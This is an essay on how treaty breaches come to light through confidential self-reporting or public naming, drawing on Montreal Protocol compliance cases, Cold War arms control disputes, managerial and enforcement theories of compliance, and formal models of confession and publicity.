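# Confidential self-reporting and public naming of states that break treaties

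## Who reveals a breach, and who is told

A treaty breach can come to light through confidential self-reporting or public naming. In self-reporting, a state tells a treaty body that it has broken a rule or expects to break one. In public naming, also called naming and shaming, a government, an organisation or a campaign group publicly says that a particular state has broken a rule. Governments have tried both, mostly in environmental and arms control treaties, and scholars disagree about which does more to make states comply.

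The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. In September 2025 Israel admitted to the treaty's secretariat, which is part of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), that it had exceeded its limit for HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) records 4.33 tonnes in 2024, weighted by damage to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. Israel attributed the excess to war, and to defence and health equipment for which it said it had no feasible alternative.

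In July 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The accusation appeared in an unclassified annual report, the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2014). Russia denied the charge and responded with complaints about American weapons.

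These cases differ in who reveals the breach and who hears of it. The state itself, another state, a secretariat or a campaign group may reveal it. The audience may be a secretariat, the other parties to the treaty, or the world. The shorthand "confidential or public" combines these two questions, which makes the cases look like two ends of one scale.

UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)* allows a Montreal Protocol case to begin in three ways. A state can report itself, a state can submit concerns about another state with corroborating information, or the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, can notice a possible breach while preparing its own reports and ask the state to explain. Campaign groups cannot open a case, though the secretariat may forward information it receives from elsewhere.

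The secretariat often reveals possible breaches itself. When the Protocol's compliance committee met in autumn 2025, it considered five cases of possible excess consumption. It treated Israel's case as a self-submission. In the other four, according to UNEP, the secretariat had found the excess in the state's own figures and had written in July to ask about it. Those four states had reported the figures without pointing out the excess, so the distinction between admitting a breach and having it discovered is less clear than it seems.

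The same state can reveal a breach to a growing audience. Kile, in *Russian–US nuclear arms control*, dates the steps of the US accusation that Russia had breached the INF Treaty: the US administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia from May 2013, told its NATO allies in January 2014 and went public that July. The State Department published the previous edition of its compliance report in July 2013, when the United States was already accusing Russia directly, but Thielmann, in *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report*, saw little change in it from the year before.

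Some admissions also become public, even when the procedure is called confidential. Under the Montreal procedure, committee members must protect information they receive in confidence and keep it out of the committee's report, but anyone may ask for the report. UNEP's public list of the committee's recommendations names Israel, gives both tonnages and notes that Israel reported itself. The procedure can protect the supporting detail, but the breach is still disclosed in a document that few people outside the field will open.

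### Quiet accusations and open confessions

Two combinations get less attention than they deserve, and the Soviet Union supplied good examples of both within a year.

In October 1989 a leading Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a huge secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had promised in a 1972 convention not to develop such weapons. Britain and the United States did not announce what he had told them. Their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest in private on 14 May 1990, and the American secretary of state followed up by handing over papers in person. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published the internal Soviet documents, which show officials arguing over how much to say and settling on denial. The talking points that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took to a meeting that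 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiation, the protest led to a first Western visit in January 1991, and the visitors came home more suspicious than before.

Nine months earlier, Shevardnadze had reviewed four years of foreign policy before the Soviet legislature in Shevardnadze (1989), *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes his admission that a radar station at Krasnoyarsk was "an open violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. He told the truth about the radar in public but made a false statement in private about the biological programme. Whether he spoke publicly or privately probably explains little of the difference. He compared the station in size to the Egyptian pyramids, and the United States had made its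 removal a condition of concluding a treaty on strategic weapons. The biological programme had a civilian cover story that the Soviet leadership still hoped would hold.

Russia admitted to the Soviet germ weapons programme after the Soviet Union had collapsed, first to a few foreign leaders and later in public. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, told Western leaders about the programme in early 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American allegations were true, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. Russian ministry officials later said publicly that banned work had continued until March 1992, as The Independent reported in *Russia broke germ weapons ban*.

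Campaign groups mostly make their claims public, even when they address a treaty body. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) went to the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's aid fund, and the group also put it online. It reported that HCFC production in developing countries had exceeded consumption every year since 2014. The figures were totals for 147 countries, so the discrepancy can't be attributed to any one of them. NRDC, an American environmental group, came closer to accusing a single country. Citing recent studies, it wrote that eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 per cent of the gap between measured and reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant.

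| Who reveals | A treaty body or one government hears | The world hears |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | North Korea tells the ozone secretariat in March 2024 that it exceeded its 2021 limits through a calculation error | The Soviet foreign minister admits in October 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty |
| Another state | The US and British ambassadors protest in Moscow in May 1990 about biological weapons | The US State Department accuses Russia in July 2014 of violating the INF Treaty |
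| A secretariat | The ozone secretariat writes to Zambia in July 2025 about its refrigerant figures | UNEP's list of committee recommendations names Zambia under "non-compliance with control measures" |
| A campaign group | The Environmental Investigation Agency briefs the ozone fund's committee in December 2025, in a paper that is also online | NRDC links part of the HFC-23 gap to China |

North Korea privately admitted a tiny excess. According to UNEP's list, it consumed 58.03 tonnes of HCFCs in 2021, against a promised limit of 58.00. Two of its representatives explained the excess to the secretariat in person, but the government never sent the written correction called for in the rules, and the committee kept listing the matter as unexplained.

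### Declarations, committees, verification and attribution

A declaration is the data a treaty requires a state to submit about its activities, stocks or facilities, when it joins or at regular intervals. Parties to the Montreal Protocol declare their production of and trade in controlled chemicals every year, and 197 of them had done so for 2024 by July 2026, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). In a self-report, a state goes further and says that it has broken the rule or is about to. Israel made a declaration and a self-report in the same submission.

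Parties to a treaty can set up a compliance committee to examine possible breaches and recommend help or penalties. The Montreal Protocol's committee has ten member states, which the parties elect for two-year terms, and it normally meets twice a year. A state may not help draft the recommendation on its own case. In July 2026 the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the other members discussed data that both countries had failed to send. The committee seeks an "amicable solution" and cannot punish anyone. It sends recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which makes the decisions.

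Verification means checking declarations against independent evidence. The INF Treaty provided for notifications, on-site inspections and "national technical means", meaning a country's own satellites and other sensors. Its inspections ended in May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. The missile tests at issue in 2014 reportedly began in 2008, so the United States had to make its case from intelligence that it was unwilling to show, and Russia complained about this. Environmental treaties can sometimes use evidence that anyone may inspect. Around 2014, the HFC-23 emissions expected from countries' reports fell steeply, but the emissions trend that scientists inferred from air measurements did not.

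Those measurements establish that somebody is emitting more than the reports imply. Identifying the emitter requires attribution, which is an official finding, based on evidence, of who committed a prohibited act. An estimate that places part of the excess in a region of China is not such a finding.

### Incapacity, error and intent

States break treaties for different reasons, and the ozone committee's recent cases include all the main ones.

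North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits again in 2023 and 2024. It told the secretariat that it could not comply because United Nations sanctions had cut off the technical and financial help its plan depended on. In 2025 the other parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea. According to UNEP, they had never before used such a severe measure under the Protocol. The committee has since asked for a summary of what the sanctions forbid, which suggests that it has not entirely dismissed North Korea's explanation.

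Zambia's apparent breach was a counting error. The country reported that its refrigerant consumption for 2024 was equivalent to 1,166,837 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 699,513. In October 2025 it blamed a typing mistake, then sent new figures that were still too high, and the parties adopted a formal decision naming it as non-compliant. Zambia did not explain until March 2026 that its officials had counted refrigerant mixtures and then counted their ingredients again. The corrected figures put the country within its limit.

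Israel acted with intent, at least in the sense that its government chose to exceed its limit. An emergency order of November 2023 lifted the import limits for critical defence and medical uses. Israel did this openly and gave a reason, unlike the Soviet government, which deliberately committed a breach with its germ programme and meant to keep it secret.

The labels are not entirely reliable, partly because the state in question usually chooses its own. Israel used the paragraph of the procedure meant for a state that cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". It argued that no alternative equipment existed, which makes a deliberate decision sound like an incapacity, though both descriptions are partly accurate. Governments have good reason to choose the more forgiving label. The best response to breaches depends on how common each kind is. The managerial school blames most breaches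 on incapacity or unclear rules and so favors dialogue and help, while the enforcement school holds that demanding treaties need detection and punishment.

The kind of breach also limits who can reveal it. A state cannot report an error it has not noticed, so someone else has to check its figures. A state that is hiding a breach will not volunteer it unless it expects exposure anyway or the government changes, as in Russia in 1992. Self-reporting is therefore best suited to breaches a government knows about and is willing to explain.

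### What would count as success

Researchers have used different measures to judge whether confidential self-reporting and public naming work, and either method can do well on one measure but badly on another.

The simplest measure is the number of breaches that states admit, but it is hard to interpret because a rise may come from more candour or from more breaches. Distinguishing between the two requires an independent estimate of how many breaches occurred.

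Behaviour after a breach is closer to what a treaty is for. Israel's consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, well inside its limit. But Israel submitted its plan for returning to compliance in March 2026, after that year had ended, so the committee's review of the plan can hardly have caused the fall. The period a researcher picks also matters. In January 2025, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines restricted imports to about 68 per cent below its 2024 consumption. It came back within its limit, then raised the quota in 2026 because servicing firms could not meet demand. A study that stopped at 2025 would record only the return to compliance. In 1996, David Victor asked more broadly how much the Montreal procedure added to the treaty's effectiveness, in an early assessment whose foreword credits the procedure with significant contributions after only six years.

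Deterrence is the hardest of the four to observe because it concerns breaches that never happen, whether by the same state or by others watching. For example, no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, so the suspension of trade with it cut off little or no declared supply. Most of the suspension's value must lie in what other governments conclude from it, which nobody has measured.

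Another measure is whether the treaty survives. An accurate accusation can still leave the accuser unwilling to keep the agreement. The United States, for example, withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Survival can also make a weak treaty look stronger than it is, since a treaty may last for decades because its members have agreed not to look closely for breaches.

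Competition in AI makes it harder to choose between confidential self-reporting and public naming, because a state that admits to an oversized training run (the computation that produces an AI model) also reveals something to its rivals about what it can build. No binding AI treaty of this kind existed in December 2026, so any claim about how one would work is based on other treaties and on proposals.

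## The managerial and enforcement theories of compliance

The managerial and enforcement theories, the two main explanations of why states keep treaties, date from the 1990s. Neither began as a theory about secrecy, so using either to assess confidential reporting or public naming requires some extra assumptions.

### The managerial argument

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, made the best-known case for the managerial view. *On Compliance* (1993) starts from the premise that states usually mean to keep the treaties they join. Their longer book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), builds on the same argument.

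The Chayeses give three reasons for the premise. Officials have little time, and following a rule takes less time than recalculating the national interest. A government that has spent years negotiating a treaty has usually shaped the text to suit its interests. And officials, like other people, mostly feel that they ought to obey the law. The Chayeses admit that nobody can prove any of this from the record. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the premise as a working assumption because it directs attention to things that treaty drafters can change.

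If states mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than bad faith. One cause is ambiguous rules. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, so whether they were allowed was open to argument. Another is limited capacity. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing, but a pollution treaty requires it to regulate thousands of firms. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to collect the figures. Industries also take years to change, so an assessment made partway through will show breaches that would have ended on their own.

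The last premise is that governments rarely use military and economic sanctions, because these cost the states that impose them, are hard to organise and may not work. The Chayeses argue that treaties survive anyway, much as a motorway still functions when most drivers exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour. They conclude that remedies should fit the causes of non-compliance, with procedures for settling disputes where the rule is unclear, money and technical help where capacity is short, and transparency throughout. They call the everyday method "jawboning", which means pressing a government to explain itself until it runs out of poor excuses.

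The managerial theory's weakest claim is that wilful breaches are rare. The Chayeses support it with examples and with what they call "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". Known breaches are a poor sample, because a government that breaks a treaty deliberately has the most reason to hide it. Washington accused the Soviet Union of treaty violations every year, and the Chayeses judged all of them open to argument except the Krasnoyarsk radar. Those accusations included the germ weapons programme, which Yeltsin had admitted to Western leaders the year before the article appeared.

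### From dialogue to confidential dialogue

The Chayeses argue that dialogue works best, but they do not argue that it works best when confidential. That conclusion also assumes that a government will admit more when fewer people are listening, and that the treaty body can do its work without telling anyone else.

The second premise fits poorly with the Chayeses' own list of causes. When a state lacks capacity, the countries paying for its help will want to know what has gone wrong. When a rule is unclear, a private settlement leaves every other state as uncertain as before. The Chayeses think states help settle what a rule means by arguing about it, often with "a wider public audience" listening. They also describe a legal unit that the Pentagon set up in the 1980s to check each test of its planned space-based missile defence against the ABM Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously,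 but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. The Chayeses doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

The first premise is more plausible. A minister may well tell a secretariat in confidence something that the opposition would use at home or a rival would use abroad. But this concerns what a government stands to lose by confessing, which is the subject of formal models of confession, and it does not follow from the idea that most breaches are innocent. If anything, innocent breaches are the easiest for a government to admit in public.

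The Chayeses describe exposure as something close to a sequence. Other states examine a government's excuses in venues "public and private", and most governments turn out to have a fair one. The process isolates the few that have none, and these must then obey the rule or openly flout it, which even a powerful state finds uncomfortable. The Chayeses also welcome campaign groups that press for more compliance than governments would choose. One of their examples is the 1989 ban on trade in ivory. Japan had a legal right to opt out but gave it up, and the head of its environment agency said the aim was "to avoid isolation in the international community". Embarrassment was not the only pressure on Japan. The other parties had also signalled that they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto, and the United States had hinted at trade sanctions.

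The managerial theorists' main example of persuasion is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia, yet for years Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. Repeated argument weakened that excuse. But the United States also publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation every year, and had made progress on new arms agreements depend on the outcome. Persuasion, publicity and pressure over arms agreements all came before the Soviet admission, so the case can't show which of them produced it.

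Research on human rights treaties, which require states to report regularly on their own conduct, gives the managerial view some support. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, note that recent studies associate such reporting with better rights practices. One proposed explanation is that groups inside the country can use the reports to hold their government to account, which requires the reports to be public. Because the reports are routine, they provide little evidence of what a government does when it has a serious breach to admit.

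### Depth of cooperation

The enforcement school accepts most of the managerial school's facts. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states mostly comply and that penalties are rare, but they deny that penalties are therefore unnecessary.

They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music budgets attends concerts in two districts and counts the mistakes. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break. Because of this selection problem, a high rate of compliance may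 mean only that the treaties require little.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps emissions at a level countries were going to reach anyway has no depth. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing or the trend before it as a stand-in, and they concede that both are crude.

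To see why depth matters, suppose two states can sign either a shallow treaty or a deep one. The numbers are each state's annual payoff compared with having no treaty.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 each | 6 each |
| One cheats | 3 for the cheat, −1 for the other | 16 for the cheat, −10 for the other |
| Extra gain from one year's cheating | 1 | 10 |
| Cost to the cheat of each year's suspension | 2 | 6 |
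| Years of suspension needed to deter cheating | 1 | 2 |

The only penalty is to suspend the treaty for a while, which returns both states' payoffs to zero. Under the shallow treaty, a state that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 for each year of suspension, so one year is enough to deter it. Under the deep treaty, it gains 10 and loses only 6 a year, so deterring it takes two years. Suspension also hurts the innocent state, which loses the same 6 a year. If both states know that neither would tolerate more than one year of suspension, they will not trust the deep treaty and will sign the shallow one.

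Weak penalties would then leave each state worse off by 4 a year, the difference between the two treaties. But an outside observer would find perfect compliance and no penalties imposed, and might conclude that penalties do not matter.

Downs and colleagues apply the same logic to tariffs. In their model, both countries would charge 100 per cent without a treaty, and each values a payoff in the next period at 95 per cent of the same payoff now. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is 37.19 per cent, and it requires the threat of ending the treaty permanently. This limit exists because countries give less weight to more distant losses. Losing the treaty's benefits in every future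 period is only nineteen times as bad as losing one period's benefits now, since 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on adds up to 19. No suspension is long enough to deter a country that would gain more than that from a single round of cheating.

The penalty only has to outweigh what the state gained by cheating. It does not have to match the offence or compensate the victim. It may come from a treaty body, a single trading partner that objects, or a domestic court.

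The history they cite mostly fits their argument. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which suggests that compliance was high at first partly because the promises were easy to keep, though by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase out CFCs completely. In world trade, where the rules did become more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties at the same time. The old trade regime had authorised retaliation only once, and the World Trade Organization, agreed in the early 1990s, made authorisation close to automatic.

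The INF Treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it abolished a whole class of missiles but contained no penalties. They discount it, along with other arms treaties of the period, arguing that the collapse of the Soviet system made the earlier trend a poor guide. This is a little convenient, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987 and destroyed its missiles before it collapsed. The later American accusation that Russia had broken the treaty fits their theory better, because the main penalty available was withdrawal, and the United States eventually withdrew.

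They also suggest that governments keep penalties weak on purpose. A leader who may one day need to protect a struggling industry wants penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to bear in an emergency. A lenient procedure for states that confess may exist for the same reason, because every government wanted a way out for itself, or it may reflect trust that most breaches are innocent.

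The managerial school treats oil tankers as evidence for its theory, but the enforcement school claims the case too. From 1954 a treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it because nobody could see what they did. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water on new tankers, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. The Chayeses point out that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule made breaches easier both to detect and to punish, the two effects are hard to separate, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

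### How rules take root inside a state

Both theories treat the state largely as a single party facing other states. Harold Hongju Koh, another American international lawyer, argued in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) that they neglect what happens inside the state. On his account, obedience develops in three stages. First, another party, perhaps a foreign government or a campaign group, challenges a state's conduct. The challenge then forces an argument about what the rule requires. In the last stage, which Koh called internalisation, officials, legislators or judges absorb the resulting interpretation into domestic law and routine, and the state then follows the rule without deciding each time whether to do so.

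The Pentagon's legal unit is a fair example. The Reagan administration wanted to read the ABM Treaty loosely, but Congress insisted on the traditional reading for tests. Defense Department lawyers then turned that reading into a checklist for engineers. The pressure came from Congress, which controlled the money, and no foreign government imposed a penalty. Koh's account therefore works best for countries where a court or parliament can overrule the executive. It is harder to apply to a secret programme in a closed state, where the people who might take up the rule do not know that anyone is breaking it.

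### Compliance as a poor measure

Both theories assume that compliance is what needs explaining. *Beyond Compliance* (Howse and Teitel, 2010) argues that scholars pay it too much attention. Counting breaches requires assuming that everybody agrees on what a rule means, but the parties are often fighting about its interpretation. States also bargain around rules. Canada and the United States settled a long dispute over timber partly because Canada doubted that Washington would obey further rulings against it. The rules plainly shaped that settlement, but researchers studying compliance would have trouble classifying it.

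Some states do more than a treaty requires. Howse and Teitel call this "ultracompliance", and it can defeat the treaty's purpose. For example, the world trade rules on patents let governments license cheap copies of medicines in some circumstances, but the American government and drug companies persuaded many countries that the exception was practically unusable.

Their strongest example is the Helsinki Accord of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted basic human rights norms. Its governments hardly complied, but dissidents could now cite their promises, and the governments could no longer dismiss human rights as a Western invention. The broken promises arguably hastened the end of communist rule. States can also comply with a treaty that does little good. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling treaty fully obeyed their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the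 quotas were too high.

The criticism is sound, but if bargains, changed vocabularies and the fall of governments all count as effects of a treaty, almost anything can, and a theory becomes hard to refute. A workable compromise is to record compliance and behaviour separately. A country that cuts its emissions by 40 per cent when the treaty demands 50 is in breach, yet it has done more than a country that was already below its limit when it signed.

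### What each theory predicts

None of these writers set out a theory of confession, but their premises imply one.

| Theory | Confession | Public naming |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | States readily report breaches caused by error or incapacity, above all when help follows, and then improve without a penalty | Does little for a state that lacks capacity, but moves a wilful offender whose excuses have run out |
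| Enforcement | States admit small breaches and those they expect others to discover; admissions get rarer as treaties get deeper, unless concealment costs more | Changes behaviour only if it leads to a cost, such as retaliation or lost trade |
| Internalisation (Koh) | States report when domestic law and official routine require it, even if the current government would prefer not to | Works slowly, and only if courts, legislators or officials take up the charge at home |

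Many real cases fit every row of the table. When North Korea admitted exceeding its refrigerant limit by 0.03 tonnes, it was poor, the breach was tiny and the secretariat would have seen the figures anyway. The Montreal Protocol offers help and can also suspend trade, so we cannot tell from a state's return to compliance which of the two persuaded it.

The best tests of the two theories are cases in which a capable government faces a demanding rule and could gain a lot by cheating. If such governments usually hide their breaches until someone catches them, and then change course only under threat, that is evidence against the managerial theory, at least for treaties of that kind. If they voluntarily report breaches that are damaging to admit and that nobody was likely to find, or change course after criticism that did them no harm, that is evidence against the enforcement theory.

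Whether criticism is ever free of penalty depends on whether lost reputation counts as one. An enforcement theorist can always say that a named state lost reputation, and that this was the penalty. Every success of public naming then confirms the theory, and no result could count against it. Chayes and Chayes made a similar complaint about scholars who explain all treaty-keeping by self-interest and add reputation when other interests don't explain it. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to look for specific losses, such as trade, aid, votes or military advantage, and check whether naming still works when there are none.

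## Formal models of when a state will admit a breach

Economists developed the basic theory of self-reporting for domestic law, where a regulator can inspect a factory and fine its owner. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked what a regulator gains by letting violators report themselves.

### Confession in domestic law

Suppose a regulator inspects each factory with probability p and imposes a fine s on every violator it finds. An owner who cares only about expected cost will break the rule if the gain exceeds p × s. If owners can confess first, pay a smaller penalty r and avoid inspection, a violator will confess if r is no more than p × s.

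For example, suppose 1,000 factories each face a one in ten chance of inspection and a fine of 100 for polluting. The expected fine is 10, and 200 owners gain more than that by polluting. Without confessions, the regulator makes 100 inspections. If it offers a penalty of 10 to anyone who confesses, deterrence is unchanged, because the same 200 owners still gain more than 10 by polluting. But all 200 confess, so the regulator inspects only a tenth of the other 800, making 80 inspections instead of 100. Owners who dislike risk have a further reason to confess, because the penalty for confessing is certain.

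The remaining 80 inspections will find nothing, but the regulator can't drop them, because the violators confessed only to avoid the risk of inspection. An observer who judged the inspections by what they found would make the same mistake as the school board member in Downs and colleagues' story.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider owners who confess to less than they have done. Suppose it costs 20 to confess to the worst offence and 5 to confess to a minor one, and that the most anyone can pay in total is 100. An owner guilty of the worst offence could save 15 by admitting only the minor one, but would pay another 95 if inspected. To deter owners from hiding the worst offence, the regulator must inspect about 16 per cent of those who admit the minor offence and 20 per cent of those who admit nothing. It need not inspect those who admit the worst. If a treaty body stopped inspecting states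 that admitted a minor breach, states could admit one to avoid being inspected for a serious breach.

How much a confession saves depends on how the authority looks for breaches. When police know that somebody has committed a crime but not who, a single confession can end the search. Air measurements that reveal unreported HFC-23 put governments in a similar position, except that more than one country may be responsible. But police watching a road for speeding drivers must stay there even if one driver confesses. Satellites that watch for missile tests are more like the roadside police, so confessions would do little to reduce the cost of surveillance under an arms control treaty. Confessions may still be valuable there because they come early. Kaplow and Shavell mention that a prompt report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

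### From firms to states

Kaplow and Shavell assume an authority that sets the probability of detection (p), the penalty for a detected breach (s) and the penalty for a confessed one (r), and that keeps its word. No treaty body has that much control. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for instance, decide how to respond to a confession only after hearing it. A government thinking of confessing therefore has to guess r. It also has to guess s, since other states may be unwilling to accept the losses that punishing it would bring them.

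Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators stay silent because they know their own chance of being caught is unusually low. Others stay silent because they do not realise they have broken a rule, or because the discount for confessing is too small. The first group probably matters more among states than among factories, since a government with a secret weapons programme knows how well it has hidden the programme and can close its territory to inspectors.

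States also face consequences that are missing from the domestic model. Public exposure may cost a government votes, allies or trade, while a confession may bring technical help. The following extension is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from Kaplow and Shavell. Let h be the cost of public exposure, q the chance that a confession becomes public, and a the value of the help that a confessing state receives. Assume that a state caught hiding a breach is always named. The state confesses if

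r + qh − a ≤ p(s + h).

The left side is the expected loss from confessing, and the right side is the expected loss from staying silent. In one example, r = 2, h = 5, a = 1 and s = 10.

| Chance that a confession becomes public (q) | Expected cost of confessing | The state confesses once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.40 |

With q at 0.2, a state confesses if it puts the chance of detection above about 13 per cent. If every confession becomes public, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. Confidentiality therefore changes the decision only for states whose estimates fall between those two figures. A state that puts the chance at 50 per cent would confess even if its confession were certain to become public. At 5 per cent, a state would stay silent even if the treaty body never leaked, because its expected loss is 0.75 from silence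 and 1 from confession.

When detection is this unlikely, more help can make confession worthwhile, but more secrecy cannot. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and q at 0.2, raising the value of the help from 1 to 2.25 would be enough. But if the help were worth more than 3, states would gain by breaking the rule and then confessing.

Confidentiality can also weaken deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell's model does not show this effect because it holds deterrence constant by setting r equal to p × s. Suppose the chance of detection is 30 per cent, so that a state that stays silent expects to lose 4.5. If confessions are public, the state prefers silence and will break the rule only for a gain above 4.5. If q falls to 0.2, a state that confesses loses only 2, so a state that stands to gain 3 will break the rule and confess. The treaty body could restore deterrence by raising the penalty for confessing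 from 2 to 4.5. The trade-off between encouraging confession and deterring breaches matters for deliberate breaches such as Israel's emergency imports, but much less for counting errors such as Zambia's, which no government chooses to make.

The two routes also support each other, because confidentiality attracts confessions partly by offering states a way to avoid public naming. If states that were caught also went unnamed, the expected loss from staying silent would be only p × s, and the threshold at q = 0.2 would rise from 0.13 to 0.20.

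The inequality only approximates how real governments decide. Being caught in a lie probably embarrasses a government more than a leaked confession does, so h should be larger on the right side than on the left, which favours confession. Among military rivals, the state would also have to count the harm from anything the other side learns about its capabilities from the admission. Nobody has measured these quantities for a treaty, so the direction in which the thresholds move matters more than their exact values.

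### How publicity affects other states

The inequality covers only one state and one treaty body, but other governments may also change their behaviour when they hear of a breach. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can spread cheating in two ways. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government that learns others are cheating may conclude that the rule carries less stigma than it thought. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a neighbour has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to protect itself.

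One model has an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. The violator moves first, and only the enforcer sees what it has done. If there has been a breach, the enforcer either publishes its evidence or hides it at a slight loss to itself. Once exposed, the violator may return to compliance and be forgiven, or carry on and accept punishment. The onlooker then decides whether to comply. The enforcer hides the breach if the violator would not back down and the onlooker would comply as long as it was unsure whether a breach had occurred, and publishes in every other case.

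An invented example shows how doubt about a neighbour's weapons can keep a state from arming. Suppose that keeping a ban on nuclear weapons is worth 5 to the onlooker, having the weapons is worth 3, and matching an armed neighbour is worth another 4. If the neighbour has no weapons, the onlooker prefers to keep the ban, by 5 to 3. If the neighbour is certainly armed, the onlooker prefers to arm, by 7 to 5. If the onlooker is unsure, it will keep the ban as long as it thinks the chance of an armed neighbour is below one half. Published proof that the neighbour is armed raises that chance to one, so the onlooker arms.

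This example and the formal model use only the threat mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's benefit from complying is the same however many others comply, so widespread cheating cannot discourage the onlooker unless it also creates a threat. They support the pessimism mechanism with sociological research and the papers of American officials. This mechanism seems plausible, especially for a young treaty, but their model does not establish it.

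Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on American responses to 13 secret nuclear programmes. They found that Washington concealed five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, they found, American officials doubted that the programme could be reversed and feared that other states would follow. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They worried that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that other countries would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September the two governments agreed to keep the weapons secret, though the New York Times reported on them the following year.

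Washington did not expect Brazil to yield to pressure, but it thought that Argentina, the obvious neighbour to react, was unlikely to build a bomb in response, so it did not hide the Brazilian programme. It did expect pressure to work on South Korea, which depended on American trade and military protection. South Korea suspended its programme in 1976.

All 13 cases fit the model, though Carnegie and Carson concede that other motives could also explain the concealment of Pakistan's programme. Their broad definition of publicity includes telling other governments privately. In the South Korean case, American officials quietly consulted nuclear suppliers and leaked to newspapers. They also count programmes in states that had not joined the treaty, such as Israel, as breaches of a general norm. Above all, the documents show what American officials feared, which is weaker evidence than a case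 in which publicity led another country to arm.

The model also requires an enforcer that knows more than the onlooker, cannot invent a breach and prefers one violation to two. Commercial satellites, leaks and social media make it harder for the enforcer to know more than the onlooker. An enforcer may also want to protect a friend or embarrass an enemy. Carnegie and Carson argue that alliances do not explain the pattern, since neither Iraq nor India was an American ally.

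Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment does harm in the longer term. Once governments know that the enforcer sometimes hides breaches, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm against violations that never took place. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to make an exception when a serious case arises.

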